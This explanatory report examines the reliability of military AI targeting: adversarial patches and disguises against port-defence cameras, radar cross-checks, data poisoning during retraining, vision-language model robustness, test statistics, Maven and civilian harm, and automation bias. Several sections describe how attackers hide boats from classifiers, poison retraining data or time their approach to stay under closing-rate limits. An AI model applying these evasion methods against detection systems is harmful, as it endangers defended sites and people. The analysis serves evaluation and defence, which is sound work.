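Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, examined a looser combination for defending ports against uncrewed explosive boats. A shore camera classifies approaching boats, radar tracks them, and the system raises an alarm if radar tracks a boat that the camera has not reported. An attacker can try to hide the boat from the camera with a computed pattern on the hull, or try to make the camera label it harmless.

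Reifschneider tried both by adding patterns to pictures of such boats. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the pattern hid the boat in 6 of 33 pictures (18 per cent) for one detector and 8 of 35 (23 per cent) for another. When the attacker knew only the detector's general family, the rates were between 18 and 29 per cent, and against a different kind of detector they fell to between 5 and 8 per cent. The differences between the first two groups could be due to chance, because with 33 pictures a measured rate of 18 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 34 per cent. Glare and spray made the patterns more effective, raising the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

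None of the 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. If the attempts had been independent, this would suggest a true success rate below about 0.7 per cent, but they reused a few dozen pictures. They also used only one method of making patterns. Reifschneider cites earlier work in which patterns made a detector label cars as buses more than 90 per cent of the time, and suggests that smaller targets or scarcer training data might explain the difference.

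If the results hold at sea, comparing the picture with radar counters the patterns, because a boat they hide in the picture still leaves a radar track. Reifschneider assumed that an alarm based on this comparison would work but did not test it. In a crowded harbour, the system must first match each radar echo to a boat in the picture, and a mistake could cause a false alarm or suppress a real one.

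### Checking whether behaviour fits appearance

An attacker can make a boat look harmless without a computed pattern. Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats as camouflage in attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea, and some boats carried dummies that could pass for a crew. A camera would show a fishing boat and radar would show a boat, so comparing the two would raise no alarm.

Reifschneider's system compares the camera's label with the boat's movement. It looks up how boats of that kind normally move, then uses radar to check the boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how fast its distance to the protected site is shrinking. For boats labelled recreational, the limits are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Reifschneider set such limits using data on harmless traffic, aiming for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

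Nobody has published radar tracks of real attacks. To test the method, Reifschneider took one week of transponder reports from US coastal traffic, kept the recorded approach of a harmless boat up to a chosen distance, and replaced the rest with a simulated attack. The results below are for simulated attacks in which the boat was labelled recreational and the attack began within four nautical miles of the site. The angle is between the boat's course and the direction of the site.

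| Simulated attack | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Straight at 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Straight at 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| 20 knots, 45 degrees off | 12% | 90% |
| 20 knots, 60 degrees off | 11% | 27% |
| 30 knots, 70 degrees off | 99% | 27% |

The pattern follows from geometry, since a boat moving at speed *v* and angle *θ* from the direction of the site closes on it at *v* × cos *θ*. At 20 knots and 60 degrees, this is 10 knots, just under the closing-rate limit. A boat at 30 knots can also stay under that limit by steering 70 degrees off, but it exceeds the speed limit.

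An informed attacker can stay below both limits, but the attack then takes longer. From six nautical miles, an attack that never closes faster than 10.9 knots takes at least 31 minutes, while a straight run at 20 knots takes about 17. The attacker can also approach at an angle and turn towards the site for the last mile. The closing-rate check still caught 96 of 103 such attacks, but the median warning was half a minute, which is too short for most responses.

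The 121 simulated attacks at speeds typical of fast boats in each class came from only 56 recorded trips, and 104 of the attacks used the recreational label. The closing-rate check caught seven of the eight attacks under a fishing label and all nine under a sailing label, while the speed check caught none of these 17. The sailing attacks came from five trips and the fishing attacks from only three, so the closing-rate check's true detection rate for attacks under a fishing label could be anywhere from 34 to 99 per cent.

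Reifschneider also tried three general detectors of unusual movement that considered many features at once. For straight attacks at 15 to 20 knots, the best caught about 80 per cent and the other two caught 12 per cent or less. Such an attack is ordinary in most respects, so a general detector can give too little weight to the one feature that reveals it.

Using both checks together, the system raised false alarms on 37 of 757 harmless approaches (4.9 per cent). The rate was higher for recreational boats, which a fast attack boat is most likely to pose as, at 31 of 253 (12.3 per cent). At that rate, if 200 recreational boats approached a port every day, the system would raise about 9,000 false alarms on them in a year, and if there were one attack a year, almost every alarm would be false. Reifschneider therefore recommends the checks for deciding which boats to examine first, not for attacking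 boats automatically.

Transponder reports are also cleaner than radar. Many small boats carry no transponder, and real radar tracks break off or merge. The simulated boats changed speed instantly and never weaved, and the camera's label was always matched to the right boat. The percentages are better evidence of which approaches each check can catch than of how often it would catch them in a real port.

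The method depends on measuring movement with a sensor that the disguise can't affect. PercepGuard, an earlier system for self-driving cars, compared an object's label with its movement but took both from the same camera, so an attack on the camera could also fool the check. The method also depends on the target having to do something that reveals what it is. An explosive boat must approach what it attacks, but a rocket launcher can drive like any other lorry until it stops to fire.

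### Continual retraining

Retraining can correct errors that all other defences missed, but only after someone has discovered them. Even then it may not keep up. For example, monthly updates to malware detectors failed to keep up on Herzog and colleagues' newest dataset.

Edited pictures might shorten the wait for new training examples. Stein and colleagues needed only 14 real photographs of multi-spectral camouflage to adapt their editing program, which could then produce as many training pictures as they wanted. An army that captured a few images of a new disguise could do the same within days, though it would still have to test the result.

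Focusing a classifier on one disguise can weaken it against another. When Stein and colleagues raised the share of edited pictures from a quarter to half, the score on multi-spectral camouflage rose by about three points, but the score on foliage fell by six. A crew that noticed its multi-spectral covers failing could switch back to foliage.

Computed patterns produce a similar exchange, which *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes as a game of cat and mouse. Engineers train a detector on one pattern, the opponent computes another against the retrained detector, and the engineers train on that one too. Training on the first pattern makes the detector more secure against it, but by then the opponent has stopped using that pattern.

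An opponent can also corrupt the new examples used to retrain a classifier. If analysts mistake a destroyed decoy for a real launcher, its picture enters the training set labelled as a launcher, and the next version of the classifier becomes more likely to misclassify similar decoys.

Automatically updating a port's speed limit would carry the same risk. Suppose the port resets the limit every month to the speed that 95 per cent of recent recreational boats stayed under. If an opponent sends in fast but harmless boats that make up 4 per cent of the traffic, the new limit will be the speed that about 99 per cent of the other boats stay under (0.95/0.96). If the opponent's boats make up slightly more than 5 per cent, the limit rises to their speed. Reifschneider recommends setting limits from local traffic and then holding them fixed. This blocks the trick, but the limits go out of date when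 honest traffic changes.

### Vision-language models as classifiers

A vision-language model learns from images together with text, so a user can ask it in words to find a person or a vehicle under a net. Its training covers far more than one list of objects, but the evidence from 2026 so far gives little support for the hope that this makes it harder to fool than a specialised detector.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared five compact vision-language models with six object detectors. They used full access to each model to compute a separate pattern for it, then pasted the pattern onto the middle of a person in each picture. To separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering part of the body, they counted only pictures in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square.

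The patterns defeated the detectors in 18 to 78 per cent of those pictures and the vision-language models in 9 to 58 per cent, so the choice of individual model mattered more than the choice of family. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, but it was also poor at finding people in street scenes. It missed nearly half of them even without a pattern, and the comparison excludes pictures it can't handle. Its failure rate rose from 9 to 43 per cent when the researchers reworded their request but kept the pattern the same.

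The models also failed in different ways. When the pattern worked, two of the vision-language models usually returned nothing. The other three, which write the person's position as ordinary text, nearly always gave an answer, even if it was wrong, and one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, never returned an empty answer. A missing answer can trigger an alarm if radar shows that something is there. A wrong position may look like a normal detection, and because it comes without a confidence score, the system can't use a threshold to decide whether to pass the case to a human reviewer.

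New surroundings made this worse for some models. On pictures like those used to compute the patterns, InternVL3-2B returned nothing in 57 per cent of cases and a wrong position in 1 per cent. On street scenes filmed from a car, the figures were 5 and 30 per cent. Its total failure rate had fallen, but most of the remaining failures were wrong positions, which are hard for other equipment to detect. *CFCamo* (2026) tries to address this by training a vision-language model to abstain when it should not report a camouflaged object.

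Liang, Luo and Yuan added all the patterns digitally, and they tested pictures of people, not vehicles under ordinary camouflage. The evidence on ordinary camouflage is mixed. *Discover, Segment, and Select* (2026) describes promising results from large multimodal models that outline camouflaged objects without task-specific training. It also notes that earlier methods of this kind become notably less accurate when a scene contains several camouflaged objects, as it would with a battery of launchers.

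Detectors that accept any description in words have a related weakness. *SDDF* (2026) reports that they often fail on camouflaged objects because the object and its background have similar features. Stein and colleagues used one such detector, which had learned from large collections of images and text before they trained it on military vehicles. It still lost about 30 points on camouflaged ones. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier attacks that linking images to language doesn't by itself make a model robust.

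None of these studies compares a large vision-language model with a specialised detector on the same camouflaged military vehicles. The models that Liang, Luo and Yuan tested were small enough to run on a drone or robot. Much larger models might do better, but a small drone couldn't carry the computers they need, and sending the pictures elsewhere requires a radio link that the enemy can jam.

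## What tests and field data show about reliability

An army can find out how often a classifier mistakes a bus for a launcher by testing it on vehicles the testers have already identified, or by establishing what weapons hit in real strikes. Testers can count errors exactly, but only in the conditions they chose. Field data come from real conditions, but someone has to work out what was there, and the US military has cut most of the staff of its civilian-protection centre.

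### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a classifier labels 300 vehicles in a test without an error. Its true error rate may still be above zero. A classifier that errs on one vehicle in 500, for example, has a 55 per cent chance of getting through 300 vehicles cleanly. Testers therefore look for the highest error rate at which a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time. If the classifier errs with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

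*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a classifier makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. With 300 error-free trials, the limit is 1 per cent. To support a claim of at most one error in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 error-free trials.

One error in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/*n*, so 300 trials with one error support only a claim of "below 1.6 per cent". A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the claimed limit of 1 per cent, would still fail a 300-trial test that allows no errors about a quarter of the time.

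Classifiers need much larger tests when targets are rare. If one vehicle in 2,000 is a launcher and the classifier detects 90 per cent of launchers, its false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.045 per cent for at least half its alarms to be real. To support that figure, testers would need to run it on about 6,700 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. The number of errors also depends on the number of targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven, the US military's targeting system, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If a classifier had chosen the target of every strike, an error rate of 1 per cent would have meant 135 wrong targets.

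All these calculations assume independent trials, and several images of the same vehicle are not independent. Suppose a test has 3,000 images, 100 each of 30 vehicles, and the classifier gets them all right. Counting each image as a trial gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the error rate. But the vehicle's shape, paint and load are the same in all 100 of its images, so the classifier may recognise all of them or none. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the limit is close to 10 per cent.

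The effective number of independent images usually lies between the number of vehicles and the total number of images. Survey statisticians measure how alike the results within a group are by a correlation *ρ*, and divide the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per vehicle. With 100 images per vehicle and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 59 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate is 5 per cent. A test without errors can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because there are no errors to check for clustering on particular vehicles. The cautious choice is to count vehicles and ignore the number of images. The MSTAR radar collection, for instance, has 14,557 images but only ten types of vehicle. Frames from a single drone flight also share the weather, the camera and much of the background.

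A test result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If engineers correct the classifier after a failure and run the same 300 images again, a clean result shows only that they have fixed those errors. To set a new limit on the error rate, they need to test the corrected version on vehicles that weren't in the earlier test.

### Reporting the worst condition

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of vehicles in open country, 95 per cent in towns and 30 per cent under nets. If the test has equal numbers of each, the average is 73 per cent. A crew that owns a net will use it, reducing the classifier's accuracy against that crew to 30 per cent. For targets that can't hide, the average is too low, and the classifier might be good enough.

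Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. He offered no data, but his company builds such drones and would benefit from a higher estimate.

Reporting results for each combination of conditions takes many more trials. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and four kinds of concealment make 36 combinations, and 300 clean trials in each would take 10,800. With smaller samples, the worst result is partly due to chance. If a classifier were right 90 per cent of the time in all 36 combinations and testers tried 20 vehicles in each, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of scoring 75 per cent or less in at least one. Testers should therefore repeat the worst combinations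 with fresh vehicles before they publish a figure.

Even a full table covers only the conditions the testers thought of. A red team, which plays the opponent, can look for others. The army gives the team a budget, a few weeks and perhaps a copy of the classifier, and asks it to get vehicles past the software. If the team finds a disguise that works 60 per cent of the time, the worst-case miss rate is at least about 60 per cent. If it finds nothing, an opponent with more time or better information might still succeed, so the published result should include what the team knew and how long it had.

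### The Air Force program and Maven

In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program did much worse when its data came from a different sensor. It had performed well with a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The second sensor looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was then right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 per cent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data.

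If the program had referred only cases with a score below 0.8 to an analyst, most of its mistakes could have gone unreviewed. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from this test which change lowered the program's accuracy. Simpson's figures also don't separate missed missiles from false alarms. Military Times overstated the result when it later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", since Defense One describes only a test with a second sensor.

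Maven began as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. It is now a platform, built by the software company Palantir, that combines images, radar and intelligence reports and recommends weapons for each target. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data comparing Maven's accuracy in identifying objects with that of human analysts. Military Times still relied on those figures during the Iran war in 2026. The journalist Katrina Manson gives lower figures for the earliest models in her book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites at second hand.

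| System | Conditions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force program, 2021 | New sensor and angle | About 25% |
| First Maven models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Maven, published 2024 | Overall | About 60% |
| Maven, published 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
| Human analysts, published 2024 | Overall | 84% |

The gap between Maven's 60 per cent and the analysts' 84 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 100 objects each, the gap would be about four times its standard error. A more serious concern is that Maven and the analysts may not have had the same images or the same amount of time. The figures also don't show how the analysts did in bad weather. People can't see through fog either, so the analysts' 84 per cent shouldn't be compared with Maven's 30 per cent in bad weather.

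Maven's overall accuracy depended on how often the weather was bad. If a quarter of the objects were in bad conditions and Maven identified 30 per cent of those correctly, it must have identified 70 per cent of the others correctly. In a week of sandstorms, a commander should expect accuracy of 30 per cent or less. These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier. The Pentagon has presumably retrained them since, and they may now do better.

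### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the deaths recorded by Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm, in the two years before that month and the two years after it. Airwars did the analysis with The Intercept, which published its own version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below are the figures as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the last row is calculated from them by division.

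| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. This doesn't rule out Maven as a cause, because its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks, and it may have contributed to the larger number of strikes.

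The higher toll per strike could easily be due to chance. If nine of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, which fits the published fractions, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed. Shabibi would have needed nearly 500 strikes in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence of reduced harm, but with so few strikes, a moderate reduction due to Maven could easily go unnoticed.

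US policy in Somalia also changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges all of these as contributing factors.

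The rules were loosened nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. A better comparison would set those nine months against the following two years, when the looser rules applied throughout, but it would include even fewer strikes.

The type of strike may also have changed. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation of 884 US air operations in four countries. The investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and found that night attacks caused the largest share of them. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that air strikes often support ground operations at night or around dawn, when a suspect is easier to find at home but relatives are there too. If US forces made more strikes of this kind after 2017, deaths per strike could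 have risen even if they identified every suspect correctly.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths over the entire campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The two minimums in the Maven comparison add up to 104, more than Airwars' minimum of 91, so Shabibi probably included weaker reports or used revised records. The official US count for the same campaign was five. If local people and journalists became more likely to report deaths after 2017, the toll per strike would also appear to rise. Counts of civilian deaths also leave out some mistakes, such as a US strike in September 2016, in the "before" period, that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

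The biggest gap in the field data is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi thinks it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. In one of the few exceptions, Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said publicly after strikes in Iraq that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars.

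During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two people and maimed a farm worker named Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. A test of object detection would have counted this as a success because there was a vehicle, even though the decision to attack depended on who was in it.

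Bot Mutiny notes that the Intercept article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted statement contains no error rates.

### The case that automation reduces error

A US defence official shares Palantir's view, claiming that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The best argument for this view starts from the mistakes people make without AI. NATO's analysts couldn't tell how many tanks its forces had hit in Kosovo, and US tank crews fired on their own side in exercises.

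Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school in Minab that the US struck, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. This is plausible, because software can compare every target on a long list with the latest images and search public records for each one, while people run out of time. But Albergotti is judging one case, chosen because people had failed in it. He doesn't measure how often software would catch such errors or how many false warnings it would raise.

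In the published figures, analysts identify objects correctly more often than Maven does, but an analyst working with Maven might still do better than either alone. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 6 per cent of objects. For about 43 per cent of objects, exactly one of them would be right, and in 78 per cent of those cases it would be the analyst. The team would beat an analyst working alone only if it could recognise the other 22 per cent, where Maven was right. A high confidence score from Maven would not be enough to identify those cases if Maven were as overconfident as the Air Force program.

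To settle the matter, an army would have to compare analysts alone, software alone and analysts with software on the same kinds of object, with the same images and the same deadline. The testers should assign cases to the groups at random, so that the software doesn't get the easy ones, and a red team should supply some of the objects. The testers must know the truth from another source, such as an inspection on the ground, because if analysts' labels serve as the truth, the software can't outscore them. They should also count missed targets and wrongly identified harmless objects separately, since changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

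Such a trial would need about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong targets from 2 to 1 per cent. Airwars recorded only 217 strikes in Somalia over the four years, so field data from a small campaign can't replace a trial on a test range.

Software can increase the number of strikes in a war, an effect that a trial on a range would miss. If it halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but triples the number of strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. An adequate study would therefore report mistakes per month as well as mistakes per strike, which requires investigating the strikes.

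### US testing and harm tracking in 2026

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status, and pressed all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September, according to Military Times. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, has warned that the accelerated deployment of untested AI could lead to unsafe systems and excessive civilian harm, as Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports. It adds that commanders who are supposed to verify targets may defer to the software. Hudson argues that the US has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm, and that it needs one.

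The Pentagon's capacity to investigate strikes has meanwhile shrunk. In August 2022 it adopted a plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May 2026 that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. It had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and a data platform for tracking harm was on track to start operating in October 2025.

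Senior officials then proposed major changes to the plan. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They ended funding for the data platform, stopped steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. By the end of September 2025, the Pentagon had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives.

Some of the problems had started earlier. Fifteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the plan was necessary, so the recommendation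 remains unresolved.

Two days later, members of Congress put the findings to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Representative Adam Smith accused the Pentagon of breaking the law. Driscoll replied that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption. His reply is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request in May 2025 that Congress repeal the law requiring the centre.

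Critics have questioned the review. Just Security points out that the Pentagon's inspector general was dismissed during the review, and that his successor's ties to the administration have raised concerns about its independence. According to The Intercept (2026), the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" because it played down the damage. The doubts about independence therefore give little reason to think the findings are too harsh.

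The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon document described in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the one in Minab. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm and has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant could help nine people review more files, but it can't interview survivors or inspect craters. According to Military Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut the casualty assessment team at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one.

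These cuts limit what anyone can learn about classifiers, because an army usually has to investigate a strike to find out whether the label was right. According to The Intercept, the commander of the US war in Iran said in May 2026 that the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. If so, the Pentagon can't know how many of its targets there were wrong, whether people or software identified them.

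In its first quarterly assessment of casualty reports, published in 2020, US Africa Command admitted that a strike in February 2019 had killed two civilians, only the second such admission for Somalia, according to TRT World's *US admits to killing civilians during air strike in Somalia* (2020). DeCamp (2026) writes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and harm assessments in 2025. The 104 strikes DeCamp counts for 2026 could have provided more evidence about targeting than the 64 in Shabibi's "before" period.

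Even a completed assessment can leave the error rate unknown. Africa Command confirmed that it carried out strikes near Jamaame in southern Somalia on 14 and 15 November 2025. It did not link them to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians because, it said, the evidence did not show that a link was more likely than not. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* adds that the command did not specify whether it had interviewed relatives or witnesses. A UN-led network recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area over the next three days, but its figures combine deaths from air strikes and ground fighting. Classifying this case as either a correct strike or an error could be wrong. The best course is to record it as unknown and report the error rate twice, once counting unknown cases as correct and once counting them as errors.

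The Pentagon still publishes an annual total of civilian deaths from US operations. It acknowledged 153 in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that figure excludes everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The total doesn't distinguish deaths caused by wrong identification from deaths of people near a correct target, so it can't be used to calculate a classifier's error rate.

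Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that the backlash over hundreds of civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the civilian-protection programme. The DoD Inspector General has also begun evaluating how US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and attacks its targets.

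## How people rely on automated recommendations

An analyst who works with software such as Maven has to accept its correct answers and reject its mistakes. People sometimes accept bad advice from machines or reject good advice, and experiments since the early 1990s give some idea of when they do each.

### Complacency, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Suppose an operator watches a drone's video while software marks possible launchers. After weeks of correct marks, the operator stops scanning the rest of the picture and answers messages instead. This is complacency if the operator now checks the software less than its actual reliability warrants. Then the software misses a launcher in plain view, and so does the operator. Researchers call this an error of omission, a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. Later the software marks a fire engine as a launcher, and the operator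 approves an attack even though the ladder is visible on the screen. This is an error of commission, following a wrong recommendation despite other available evidence. Both errors are forms of automation bias.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. The operator rejects a correct mark because it comes from software, and relies on something less accurate, such as a colleague's guess. Preferring a colleague who is more accurate than the software is good judgement.

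Complacency refers to how people monitor a machine, so a complacent operator can go for months without an error if the software makes none. Automation bias is the term for the errors people make when using the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, treats the two as overlapping effects in which attention is central. It found both in experts and beginners.

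How much an operator should check depends on how often the machine is wrong. A check is worth making if *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than the value of the time and other resources it uses, where *q* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *r* is the share of wrong recommendations that the check catches, and *L* is the harm avoided by catching one. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a check catches 80 per cent of those, and avoiding a wrong strike is worth a delay of 1,000 minutes. A check is then worth up to eight minutes. If the enemy sets out crude decoys and one recommendation in ten becomes wrong, a check that still catches 80 per cent of the errors is worth up to 80 minutes. An operator who keeps to the old routine is now complacent, because it leaves out checks that have become worthwhile.

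### Steady reliability and competing work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

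After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were poor and others were good, so predictability may matter as much as quality. When people only had to monitor the routine, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of its reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on other work competing for people's attention.

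Targeting software can add to reviewers' work by producing more targets to check. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. At the AI system's rate, a single reviewer working eight hours a day would have less than ten minutes for each target.

### Silent aids and wrong prompts

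*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who faced the same events without one. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an aid that prompted them when they needed to respond. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

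The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt for another six. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the average scores, from which the errors below are calculated by subtraction.

| Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid silent (6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 3.9 | 0 |
| Aid right (88) | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| All (100) | 11.3 | 16.3 |

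Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong prompts, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted the prompt. Over all 100 events, however, they made about a third fewer errors than the unaided students. The claim in the article's abstract that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed.

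These figures give a rough estimate of how often an aid can fail before people are better off without it. When the aid was right, it prevented 0.127 errors per event (11.2 divided by 88). When it failed, it caused 0.515 errors per event (6.2 divided by 12). The two effects cancel out when the aid fails on about 20 per cent of events, so an opponent who could raise the failure rate from 12 per cent to more than 20 would make the aid harmful overall. The estimate assumes that all errors are equally bad and that people don't become more careful as failures increase.

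A similar problem occurs in medicine, where no opponent is trying to deceive the system. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, an AI aid raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, or over-reliance on the aid.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so overrating it does not explain their errors. They thought it was right about 82 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in the prompts it gave, when the true figure for each was about 94 per cent. This suggests that many of them did not look at the gauges before responding. Telling operators a system's true error rate may therefore do little good unless it also changes where they look.

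Experienced pilots can also act on a false automated warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

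### Who feels responsible

People may check less when they feel that the machine shares the job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who believed the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of omission (correlation 0.44) and commission (0.66). But Skitka asked them after the flights, so some may have adopted this belief to explain their mistakes to themselves.

There is only weak evidence that making people answerable for the result helps, though it should if shared responsibility is the cause. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested experienced pilots in airline-type cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs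 did not help either.

Mosier and her colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. If an investigator asks an operator after a strike what was on the screen, the operator could give an honest but false answer.

Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce errors. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Both students in a pair had to monitor the instruments, and the second also had multiplication problems to solve. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect.

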